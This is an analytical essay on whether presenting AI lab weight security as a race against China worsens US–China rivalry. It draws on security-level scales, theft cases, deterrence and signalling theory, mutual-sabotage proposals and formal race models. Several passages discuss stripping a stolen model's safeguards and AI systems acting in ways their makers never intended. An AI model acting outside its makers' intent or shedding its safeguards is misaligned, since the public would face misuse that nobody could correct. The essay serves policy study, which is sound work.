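# Does Presenting AI Lab Security as Part of a Race Worsen US–China Competition?

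## What weight security is and the two cases for it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. It is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which a developer produces by training the model at great expense. Anyone who copies the file has the model. Weight security means the technical, physical and personnel measures used to stop people from copying the file without permission.

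In the United States, officials, executives and analysts very often argue publicly for these measures by saying that American laboratories must guard their models so that the country can stay ahead of China, or beat it. This is race framing. Its critics think that it signals hostility to Beijing, makes cooperation less likely and gives China a reason to work faster. Other people, some of them just as keen on cooperation, think that security has to come first, because no agreement on AI could last if either side could steal the other's models. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the critics are mostly talking about how the measures are justified and their opponents mostly about the measures themselves. The same measures can also be defended through nonproliferation framing, in which the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to anyone and China is one possible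 thief among many.

### What a thief would get

Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said the weights of a leading model are probably several terabytes. That is a lot of data to smuggle out of a company, but it is possible. At a steady hundred megabytes a second, five terabytes takes about fourteen hours. The thief then has a model that took the developer a world-class team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to create, and can modify it or build on it at will. The developer still has the original, but nobody can recall the copy. Running a stolen model still takes advanced chips, but far fewer than training it did.

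Much of the public dispute about Chinese "theft" concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, without access to its weights. A company opens accounts on a commercial service, sends questions in bulk and uses the answers to train its own model. Toner cites a report in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted over 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges and attributed them to the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. She told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of a competitor's training but cannot copy a whole model. She also doubted that it was the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind American ones.

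Weight theft and distillation also differ in their legal status and in the defences they require. Copying a company's secret files is a familiar crime. Distillation, according to Toner, is a breach of the terms of service. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls it industrial espionage, though the company also suggests that Congress clarify that it is illegal. Defending against distillation means spotting bad customers among good ones, which causes some trouble for the good ones. A laboratory that refused every suspicious account could still lose its weights to one engineer. Nor would perfect weight security stop customers from extracting capability through the paid service, which was the problem that the American government's distillation advisory of September 2026 concerned.

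### How secure is secure

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defines a security level for each class. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers of the matching class.

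| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
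| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows ten- or a hundredfold from each security level to the next. Insiders are included from SL3 because someone with a badge and a password can do with little money what would cost an outsider a great deal. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from the government's security agencies.

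Published assessments of the laboratories' current security are much less exact than the scale. Toner, speaking in April 2026, still relied on RAND's 2024 finding that companies could make many improvements immediately but would need heavy investment to resist stronger attackers. She described the companies as vulnerable to intrusion and to insiders, but did not assign any of them a level. Anthropic was more specific about itself in May 2025, when it announced its ASL-3 protections, which include limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It designed them to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not state programmes that might target it specifically. The company's own description would put its target at the time somewhere around SL3.

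### Who has taken what

None of the thefts that Toner lists involved weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American labs. Her remaining example is Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer. His case has changed since she described it.

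A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, the network cards that link them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still employed by Google, he founded a company in China and told investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. In an order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he wrote that the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to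 one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* puts the standard range at zero to six months, which the judge thought too light. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

So the case shows a serious leak towards China, but it is weak evidence about the Chinese state. News of the August ruling has been slow to spread. A Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in October still described Ding as convicted of giving Google's secrets to China and did not mention the ruling.

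An arrest with no Chinese connection prompted that article. On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found a recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. The Department of Justice announced a charge of intercepting oral communications in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan is not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state, and he has pleaded not guilty.

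It is still unclear why Alfozan might have done it. In a 23 November filing, reported in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, prosecutors described dozens of carefully sorted recordings of OpenAI conversations and frequent contact during the same period with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. The week before the filing, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November the judge granted bail and said there was "no spy story" at present, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. The trial is set for 20 January, though the defence wants a delay.

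Prosecutors have also brought cases involving countries other than China. The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes three engineers accused of stealing from Google and other firms and of moving confidential data to places including Iran.

Ding and Alfozan were both company insiders, the kind of threat SL3 addresses. It is a fair inference from these cases that a state could obtain weights through an insider, and the companies plainly take that risk seriously. OpenAI trains its staff with stories such as one about a spy who brings a child to a playground and makes small talk with an employee about work.

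### The race case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early, detailed version of the race case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to match human experts by about 2027, and thought the laboratories' security was so poor that they were in effect handing their work to the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted security strong enough to stop a state from taking research ideas as well as weights, and eventually a government project. He argued that a safety treaty signed while the two countries were close in capability would not hold, because either could win outright by breaking it. He proposed that America and its allies first build a lead so clear that China could see it had lost, and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and no interference in its affairs, in return for a regime to prevent the spread of superintelligence.

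The Trump administration's action plan for AI, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), directs government departments to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. It also calls for security standards that would let military data centres withstand attacks by the most capable states. Its diplomacy section covers exporting American technology to allies, enforcing export controls and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan does not propose talks with Beijing on shared risks.

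Anthropic's staff have made the race case to Congress at least twice. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the company, told a House committee in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that America could win the race to build powerful AI, and that it needed both to win and to make the technology safe. He asked for tighter controls on chips and for export restrictions on certain model weights. The testimony does not mention cooperation with China. Clark said "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China" about the risk that AI systems act in ways their makers never intended.

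Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, went further in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), telling senators that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence with the United States and wants to dominate every critical technology. His recommendations cover chips, the machines that make chips, remote access to American computing power and models, and common standards with allies. If he is right about what the party wants, there is little to discuss with it later, and he does not propose any talks. Both men spoke at hearings whose titles already described America as the leader and China as the challenger or the authoritarian, which may explain some of their tone.

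Five months after Chhabra's testimony, Anthropic published its paper on 2028, which again discusses cooperation. The company wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also supports dialogue on safety with Chinese experts, and thinks the prospects for this are best when America has a large advantage. It argues that a lead would give Washington leverage to draw Beijing into cooperation on AI governance, among other things, while a close contest would push companies in both countries to release models before making them safe. (There are also formal models of the argument that a lead gives developers time for safety.) Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, but it ends the paper by backing those who want democracies to be "winning in 2028".

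Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both put the lead first and bargaining with China afterwards. This is the part of the race case that most needs evidence, and Anthropic supplies very little. It explains why the United States would like to negotiate from far ahead, but not why a Chinese government that had fallen far behind, and had spent years hearing that this was the purpose of American policy, would trust the terms on offer. That government might have no better choice, but it might also spend whatever it took to catch up. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to constrain, which is a reason for some caution, although Chhabra says the company has given up near-term profit by refusing Chinese-owned customers.

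Little of this is about weights, though Aschenbrenner and the White House do ask for laboratories to be better protected against theft. Clark's request concerns legal exports, so it would not stop a thief. Chhabra's testimony and the 2028 paper leave out weight theft and concentrate on chips and distillation. Toner links weight security to competition most clearly, saying that the United States "cannot lead if adversaries have easy access to our best technology". She also warned the same senators that Chinese scientists are genuinely innovative, and that a policy that assumed their progress rested on theft alone would be a mistake.

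### The nonproliferation case

Clark also made the other argument in his testimony. AI, he said, is "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem", because people can misuse AI systems and because the systems can do things that nobody intended. A model that is good at biology is also good at the dangerous parts of biology. The main obstacle to a malicious user is the set of safeguards that the developer applies and maintains. These are imperfect even when the developer controls the model. When Anthropic put 24 worrying questions about biological weapons to two of its own models, the models refused 13 and 12 of them, while a model from DeepSeek refused 4. Once a model is stolen, its safeguards may be useless. Anthropic says in its 2028 paper that when a developer publishes a model's weights, users can strip out the safeguards, and the model is then available to any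 state or group that wants it. Someone who stole a model's weights could strip out the safeguards in the same way.

On this argument, the thief's nationality hardly matters. A criminal syndicate that steals a model able to find and exploit software flaws endangers both Chinese and American hospitals, and a government that steals a model may then lose it to someone worse. This argument supports mostly the same measures as the race case: fewer people with access, monitoring of those who have it, limits on outgoing data, and hardened data centres.

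The two cases sometimes support different policies. Somebody worried about proliferation has to worry about any developer, American or Chinese, who publishes the weights of a dangerous model, but the White House plan encourages American companies to publish weights so that the world builds on American models. On the nonproliferation case, Washington should also want China's laboratories to lock up their weights, and might even help them, whereas on the race case it has no reason to care. The cases also lead to different priorities on RAND's scale. Protection below SL4 does little to address the worry about China, because a leading state can get past it, but for somebody worried about every possible thief, SL2 and SL3 already shut out most of them.

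In practice, speakers mix the two cases. Clark's first recommendation on proliferation was to tighten chip controls on China, and his examples of models handled carelessly were Chinese. A listener in Beijing could reasonably take the two cases as one argument.

### The measure and the framing

The Department of Justice's announcement of Alfozan's arrest shows how loosely a security measure is connected to the language used to present it. Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, was arrested for allegedly bugging a room. In the press release, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the arrest showed the importance of "winning the global super intelligence race", while the federal prosecutor for Northern California referred to those "who seek to steal our technology" without specifying who they were. The arrest would have been the same with either statement or neither.

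This is why it makes sense to ask about the framing separately. A laboratory can move from SL2 to SL4 without giving a reason, or say it is doing so to beat China or to keep weapons from terrorists, and the upgrade hinders a thief equally in each case. If the effect on Chinese policy differs between these cases, the difference comes from the framing.

The separation is not perfectly clean, because framing can influence which measures people choose, especially in personnel security. Some Trump administration officials have named AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a vulnerability, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint. Toner wants careful vetting of individuals who handle sensitive secrets, and warns against a "sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures" that would deprive American laboratories of much of their talent. A company that screened only for links to China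 would have had no reason to scrutinize Alfozan. Beijing also hears about weights together with chips, distillation and the rest of American technology policy, so even a clear Chinese reaction may be hard to attribute to what Americans say about security in particular.

The dispute involves four claims. Critics of race framing make three of them. The first is that it signals hostility, so that Chinese decision-makers see a security measure as more threatening when Americans justify it by the need to beat China. The second is that it discourages cooperation by making Beijing less willing to talk, or to agree to anything when it does. The third is that it speeds up Chinese work by prompting China to commit money and effort, or take risks, that it otherwise would not. The fourth claim is that secure weights are a precondition for agreement, because a country that promises restraint needs to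 know that its rival cannot steal what the rival has agreed not to build. This last claim is about security itself, so whether it is true does not depend on whether Americans talk about a race.

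## What theories of threat and signalling predict

Better security at an American AI lab takes nothing away from China, so it is not obvious why Beijing would object to it. The security dilemma, an old idea in political science, explains how one state's precautions can alarm another. One state acts to protect itself, its actions make a second state less safe, and the second state responds in kind. Both may end up worse off even if neither wanted a fight.

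### Jervis's two tests

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the dilemma's severity depends mainly on two variables.

The first variable is whether attack has the advantage over defence. Jervis split this into two questions: how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. The second variable is whether outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A fortress cannot be used to invade, but a tank division can be used to invade or defend. If outsiders can tell the difference, a peaceful state can build fortresses without frightening its neighbours, and they have warning when a state buys tanks.

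| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | The most dangerous case: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A dilemma exists, but both sides can be secure at once |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and its victims get some warning | The safest case |

Weight security looks defensive, like a fortress, but it may be more like a missile shield, depending on what the protected model can do. Jervis saw that nuclear weapons upset the usual intuitions about what is defensive. A system that shielded cities from missiles would seem purely protective, but it would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation, so a rival would have good reason to think it offensive.

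If we consider only the theft of weights, attackers currently have the advantage, since stealing a model can cost far less than training one. Better security shifts the advantage towards defenders, which on Jervis's account should reduce tensions. It also does China little harm unless China was counting on theft, because a Chinese laboratory that trains its own models is no worse off when an American one restricts access to its servers.

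Rivals would worry about lab security because of the lead it protects. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first country with sufficiently advanced AI to be able to neutralize its rivals' defences easily. On this view, once AI systems do most AI research, the leader pulls further ahead and even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The leader could then stop every other AI programme by threat or by force. A Chinese planner who believed this would see securing model weights as part of an offensive plan, because the lead would be worth little if others could copy the weights. A planner who expected AI to automate many jobs but barely change the military balance would see it as a company guarding its property.

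Nobody knows which planner would be right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Effective laboratory security would make espionage harder and so weaken this reassurance.

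Weight security also does badly on Jervis's other test. Background checks, monitored networks and limits on outgoing data look much the same whether a company wants to protect its profits, keep a dangerous model from terrorists or shelter a government's bid for military dominance. Strong security can also hide the evidence an outsider would use to tell these motives apart. A laboratory that limits outgoing data can still publish what its models can do, but protecting research ideas as well as weights, as Aschenbrenner wanted, would conceal much more.

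So weight security belongs in the top row of the table, though the column is uncertain. When the measure is this ambiguous, a rival might look to its owners' stated purpose, which is one reason to think framing could matter.

### Spirals and deterrence

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of why conflicts get worse, and they lead to opposite advice.

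In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe. Each knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes the other knows it too, so it takes the other's precautions as proof of aggression. Threats increase this mistrust and reassurance reduces it. The usual example is the approach to war in 1914. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and is looking for weakness. Concessions encourage it and firmness stops it, which is the lesson people commonly draw from the 1930s.

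If China is mainly seeking security, the spiral model predicts that race framing will do harm. Chinese leaders would hear that America intends to beat them and respond by spending more on AI, which American officials would then cite as proof that they were right. Protecting model weights without race framing might still cause some alarm, but a credible explanation of its purpose would help. If China is seeking dominance, as Chhabra told the Senate, gentler language would gain nothing and poor security would help Beijing achieve its goal. Race framing also could not speed China up much, because China would already be moving about as fast as it could.

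I doubt that favouring the deterrence model means one should also favour race framing. The prospect of failing or being punished deters a thief, and talk of winning changes neither. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote the classic work on coercion, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only together with an assurance that the other side can avoid the harm by complying. "If you steal our weights, we will sanction your companies" gives Beijing a reason to hold back, whereas "We will beat you" applies whatever Beijing does. The deterrence model therefore strongly supports security measures but gives little support to race framing, except perhaps as a way to raise money for those measures.

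Rendall and colleagues make essentially a spiral argument. They think it is far from clear that China is racing to build superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Judging whether they are right about China's aims requires evidence on Chinese AI work, which Jervis's models do not provide.

### The argument against race rhetoric

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge applied this kind of worry to AI early on, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argued that the rhetoric can do damage even if nobody is seriously racing, because when people believe the winner will take everything, pausing to consider risks looks like falling behind and cooperating looks like helping the enemy. An actual race adds pressure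 to cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. This hazard is plausible, but they did not measure how the rhetoric affected anyone's decisions, in China or elsewhere.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applies the argument to the American laboratories. She says that over about two years their public messages moved from benefits for all humanity to a contest with China. The messages were meant for Washington, but Beijing could hear them too. If Chinese leaders accepted the premise that falling behind in AI means permanent subjugation, their two logical responses would be to try to catch up or to try to stop everyone, for instance by disrupting the supply of advanced chips, much of which comes from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about a preventive attack. They think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they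 find it hard to imagine leaders starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they agree that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

Werner calls weight security the most critical factor in maintaining the American advantage, and she does not want China to reach parity. But she doubts that a private company could fully secure its weights, even with government help, and suggests that this might push countries towards cooperation, since nobody can rely on keeping a lead that others can steal. Her suggestion and the claim that secure weights are a precondition for agreement could both be true, although they seem contradictory. Fear of theft might lead governments to negotiate and then make any agreement they reach hard to keep.

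An obvious objection to Werner is that the rivalry predates the language of a race, and much of her own evidence supports this objection. She describes American tariffs after 2016 and later controls on chips, to which China responded with restrictions on gallium and germanium exports and a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. China's national AI plan also dates from 2017 (Jason Ross Arnold, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025), about five years before the change of tone that Werner describes.

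I think the reply rebuts the claim that race framing created the competition, but it does not rule out that the framing makes the competition worse. To judge that, we would want to know whether China made any decision because of what Americans said rather than because of the chip controls, and Werner does not identify one.

### When words carry information

Beijing has evidence besides speeches. Its intelligence services can see data centres being built, and its companies know which chips they cannot buy. Signalling theory deals with when a statement should change the beliefs of a listener who has such evidence.

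Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to make a signal costly, and therefore believable. It can sink costs by paying up front for something a bluffer would not pay for, or tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. A statement that does neither is cheap talk, and listeners learn very little from it if governments with quite different intentions would all say the same thing.

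Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese analysts think Washington is equally likely to want dominance or only security. A government seeking dominance would talk about winning the AI race 90% of the time. A government seeking only security would still do so 80% of the time, because the phrase is popular with voters and helps with budgets. Hearing the phrase should then raise the analysts' estimate that Washington wants dominance from 50% to about 53%. If a security-seeking government would use the phrase only 30% of the time, the estimate should rise to 75%.

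The first set of numbers is probably closer to the truth. Werner herself says that rivalry with China is essentially the only framing that now wins bipartisan support for government resources, so anyone who wants money for laboratory security has a motive to use it, whatever they intend towards China. On those numbers, the analysts would learn more from Washington's silence about a race than from its talk of one. Silence would lower their estimate to 33%. It would stop being so informative if American officials noticed that it calmed Beijing, because a government bent on dominance would then keep quiet too.

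There are still several ways in which words alone might change Chinese beliefs:

- **They can explain an ambiguous action.** A data centre could be for advertising or for weapons research. The costly signals are also mixed: as Rendall and colleagues point out, Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is not what a government racing at full speed would do.
- **They can tie a leader's hands.** A president who promises voters victory over China will find it harder to sign an agreement that leaves China level. This applies much less to a company's policy paper.
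- **They can teach Beijing about the technology.** Chinese officials who think superintelligence is a fantasy might reconsider if the people closest to building it say that it will decide who rules the world. This is the mechanism in Werner's essay, and it works even if Beijing learns nothing new about American intentions.

Governments are made up of agencies with different interests. A Chinese ministry that wants a bigger budget could quote an American speech to its superiors even if intelligence analysts had judged the speech unimportant.

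Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), used the same reasoning to ask how rivals can reassure each other. A reassuring gesture has to be too risky for a government planning to exploit its rival, yet safe enough that a trustworthy one would still make it. Some popular proposals may not meet this standard. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States share research on keeping AI under control, partly because doing so would signal cooperative intentions. But if, as they also say, no country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, even a government seeking dominance would have a reason to share the research, so sharing it would reveal little about intentions. It would be a better signal if it exposed something valuable about how American models work, but that would also make Washington reluctant to do it.

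By the same standard, saying that securing model weights is only for nonproliferation is not a credible signal, because a country seeking an advantage over China could say the same. A sceptical listener in Beijing has no particular reason to believe it, though it may still be worth saying because it avoids making matters worse.

### Security and mutual sabotage

The argument so far suggests that the measure is easier to defend than the language, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a reason to worry about the measure too. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

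"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from the dominance doctrine. If one state alone had superintelligence, it could overwhelm the others, and they could not trust a promise that it would not. They would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that seemed close, first by covertly spoiling training runs and eventually by physically attacking the data centres. Knowing this, no state would dare to bid outright for dominance. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

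MAIM works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can interfere with it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give three reasons why states can currently interfere: data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, the supply chains for chips are fragile, and security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". Deterrence under MAIM therefore depends partly on poor laboratory security, so a laboratory that reached SL5 would weaken that deterrence.

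The strategy does include some security, however. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) explains that another part of it aims to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, with proposals that include securing model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI development against sabotage in ways that could look like "a drastic escalation", and they think an opaque, heavily hardened race would lead to panic. Together, the advice seems to be to keep out criminals and terrorists while leaving rival governments some ability to look in and interfere. On RAND's scale, that would be something like SL3.

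It is hard to build security that hinders theft without also hindering sabotage. A limit on outgoing data makes the weights harder to copy and does nothing to stop a missile, but vetted staff, monitored networks and restricted access would obstruct a saboteur as well as a thief. The paper's own ladder of sabotage also implies that very strong laboratory security would block the quiet, deniable steps at the bottom while leaving the data centre as exposed to bombing as before. A frightened rival would then have to choose between inaction and violence.

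Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardens its projects and ignores demands for transparency even after its rivals have begun to escalate, those rivals will have "ample confirmation" that its intentions are belligerent. Jervis would have urged caution, because a state that expects sabotage has good reason to harden its laboratories whatever else it intends, and treating that as proof of aggression can start a spiral.

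Critics mostly doubt that MAIM would be stable in the first place:

- **The rivals may not see enough.** Arnold points out that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when it released a strong model built with relatively modest resources. A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Spying to monitor a rival is also hard to separate from spying to overtake it.
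- **The trigger is unclear.** Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written with Oscar Delaney, notes that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable red line, which is a nuclear attack. AI development has no equivalent.
- **The threat may not deter.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state which stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the scheme in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence.

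Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line. They also say deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, since nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on America would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation. They think sabotage threats could slow a determined rival even if they did not stop it.

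I find the critics more persuasive on whether MAIM would be stable. If mutual sabotage is not keeping the peace, strong weight security takes away little stability, so the case against SL5 is strongest if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about MAIM. Even if the critics are right, a rival that cannot see into a laboratory may assume the worst about what is happening there. Arnold thinks American laboratories are currently much easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, so better American security would at first reduce China's advantage in seeing what its rival is doing.

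### What theory can settle

Theory is enough to show that securing model weights can do harm even though it is defensive, and that dropping the language of a race would not remove Beijing's concern about an American lead it can see for itself.

Theory also suggests that if race framing does harm, it may do more once the laboratories are well protected. A Chinese analyst who knows from good intelligence what an American laboratory is doing will barely change her mind when a senator gives a speech about an AI race. As security improves, she will know less about the laboratory, and the same speech could affect her more.

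Theory cannot establish how large any of these effects is, and it may not help much in interpreting events afterwards. Suppose that American laboratories reached SL4, the president boasted that China would now lose, and a year later Beijing doubled its spending on AI. Beijing might have acted out of fear, as the spiral model suggests, or it might have been pursuing its ambitions by another route because theft had become harder, as the deterrence model suggests. Chinese officials might also have agreed the budget long before. Telling these explanations apart would require cases in which the language changed but the security measures did not, or some record of how Chinese officials reached the decision.

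## Models of how secure weights change the incentive to race

Securing a model changes what a country gains by building it first, however that security is publicly described. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this to question the common view that better laboratory security must be good. It compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only a philanthropist who wanted everyone to have it would fund the training. If theft were impossible, the first country to build AI as capable as people could dominate the rest, so every country would have a strong reason to race. Each improvement in security between these extremes makes racing more attractive.

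Security also makes coming second much worse. A country that can steal the winner's model will soon have one too, so losing does it little harm, but a country that can't steal it has to build its own.

The post includes some evidence against its own argument. Investors gave OpenAI $40 billion in one funding round when, in the author's view, state agencies could almost certainly have stolen its models. That investment would have made little sense if theft made a model worthless. Perhaps a stolen copy is worth much less than the argument assumes. A thief needs chips to run it, and according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The developer may also have a better model within months. But if stolen copies are worth little, losing the chance to steal them should not alarm China much, so this objection weakens both halves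 of the argument. The post also leaves out misuse, and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about that.

### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers shows when a rival that cannot steal an AI model would build one instead. The rival gains 40 from having the model. If it does not build, it tries to steal the model and succeeds with probability t. If the theft fails, only the leader has the model and the rival loses L, which is large if the leader looks hostile and zero if it looks harmless. If the rival builds, it is certain to have the model, but building costs c.

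On average, not building is worth 40t − (1 − t)L to the rival, and building is worth 40 − c.

| Chance of theft (t) | Loss if only the leader has the model (L) | Not building | Building at c = 50 | Building at c = 25 | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 32 | −10 | 15 | Does not build at either cost |
| 0.8 | 60 | 20 | −10 | 15 | Does not build at either cost |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4 | −10 | 15 | Builds only at the lower cost |
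| 0.1 | 60 | −50 | −10 | 15 | Builds at either cost |

When security is poor, the leader's apparent hostility doesn't affect whether the rival builds, because stealing the weights is a good enough fallback. When security is good and building is expensive, the rival builds only if it fears the leader. Race framing could do harm in this case if it changes the rival's estimate of L. When security is good and building is cheap, the rival builds however friendly the leader sounds.

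The rival builds whenever (1 − t)(40 + L) is greater than c, where t is the chance that theft works and L is the hostility the rival perceives. An extra point of perceived hostility adds 0.9 points to the rival's incentive to build when theft works 10% of the time, but only 0.2 when it works 80% of the time. Good security therefore increases the effect of hostile language, even if the rival can see into the laboratory as well as before.

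The example leaves out the possibility that a rival builds and steals at once. Stolen secrets make building cheaper, so better security might raise c as well as lower t. If it raised c from 25 to 50, a rival facing a harmless leader would still not build. A stolen copy might not remove the whole loss L, because the leader would have more chips to run its own. The example also omits distillation, the risk of accidents and any response by the leader.

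The model's biggest omission is that China is already building AI. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. American laboratories are not yet secure against theft by states, so Chinese companies evidently have reasons to build models whether or not they could steal them. In practice, they are deciding how fast to build and how many risks to take, which a choice between building and not building cannot capture.

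### Enmity and safety in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

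A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The number μ represents how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping rarely changes who wins.

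The calculation is easiest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, and one then reduces its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the reduction makes a disaster more likely by ε. The teams have no reason to reduce safety further when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). Doubling the enmity e therefore halves s, unless the formula gives more than 1, in which case the teams choose complete safety.

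For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Framing would enter the model through enmity, e. If talk of American victory convinced Chinese leaders that they would suffer badly under it, their enmity would rise and they would accept more risk to avoid losing. The same might happen to American officials who believed their own speeches. But Armstrong and colleagues take enmity as given, so their model cannot predict whether a speech would raise it from 0.5 to 0.9 or only to 0.51. Because such talk is so common in Washington, the smaller change seems more likely.

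The model does not include weight security, because the winner always keeps its prize, but it is easy to add. Suppose the loser can copy a successful AI model with probability t, and is then as well off as if it had won. Its effective enmity falls from e to e(1 − t). With e = 1 and an even chance of theft, the teams behave as though enmity were 0.5. If μ is 1 and both teams' capabilities are known, the chance of disaster is 42%, and perfect security raises it to 67%.

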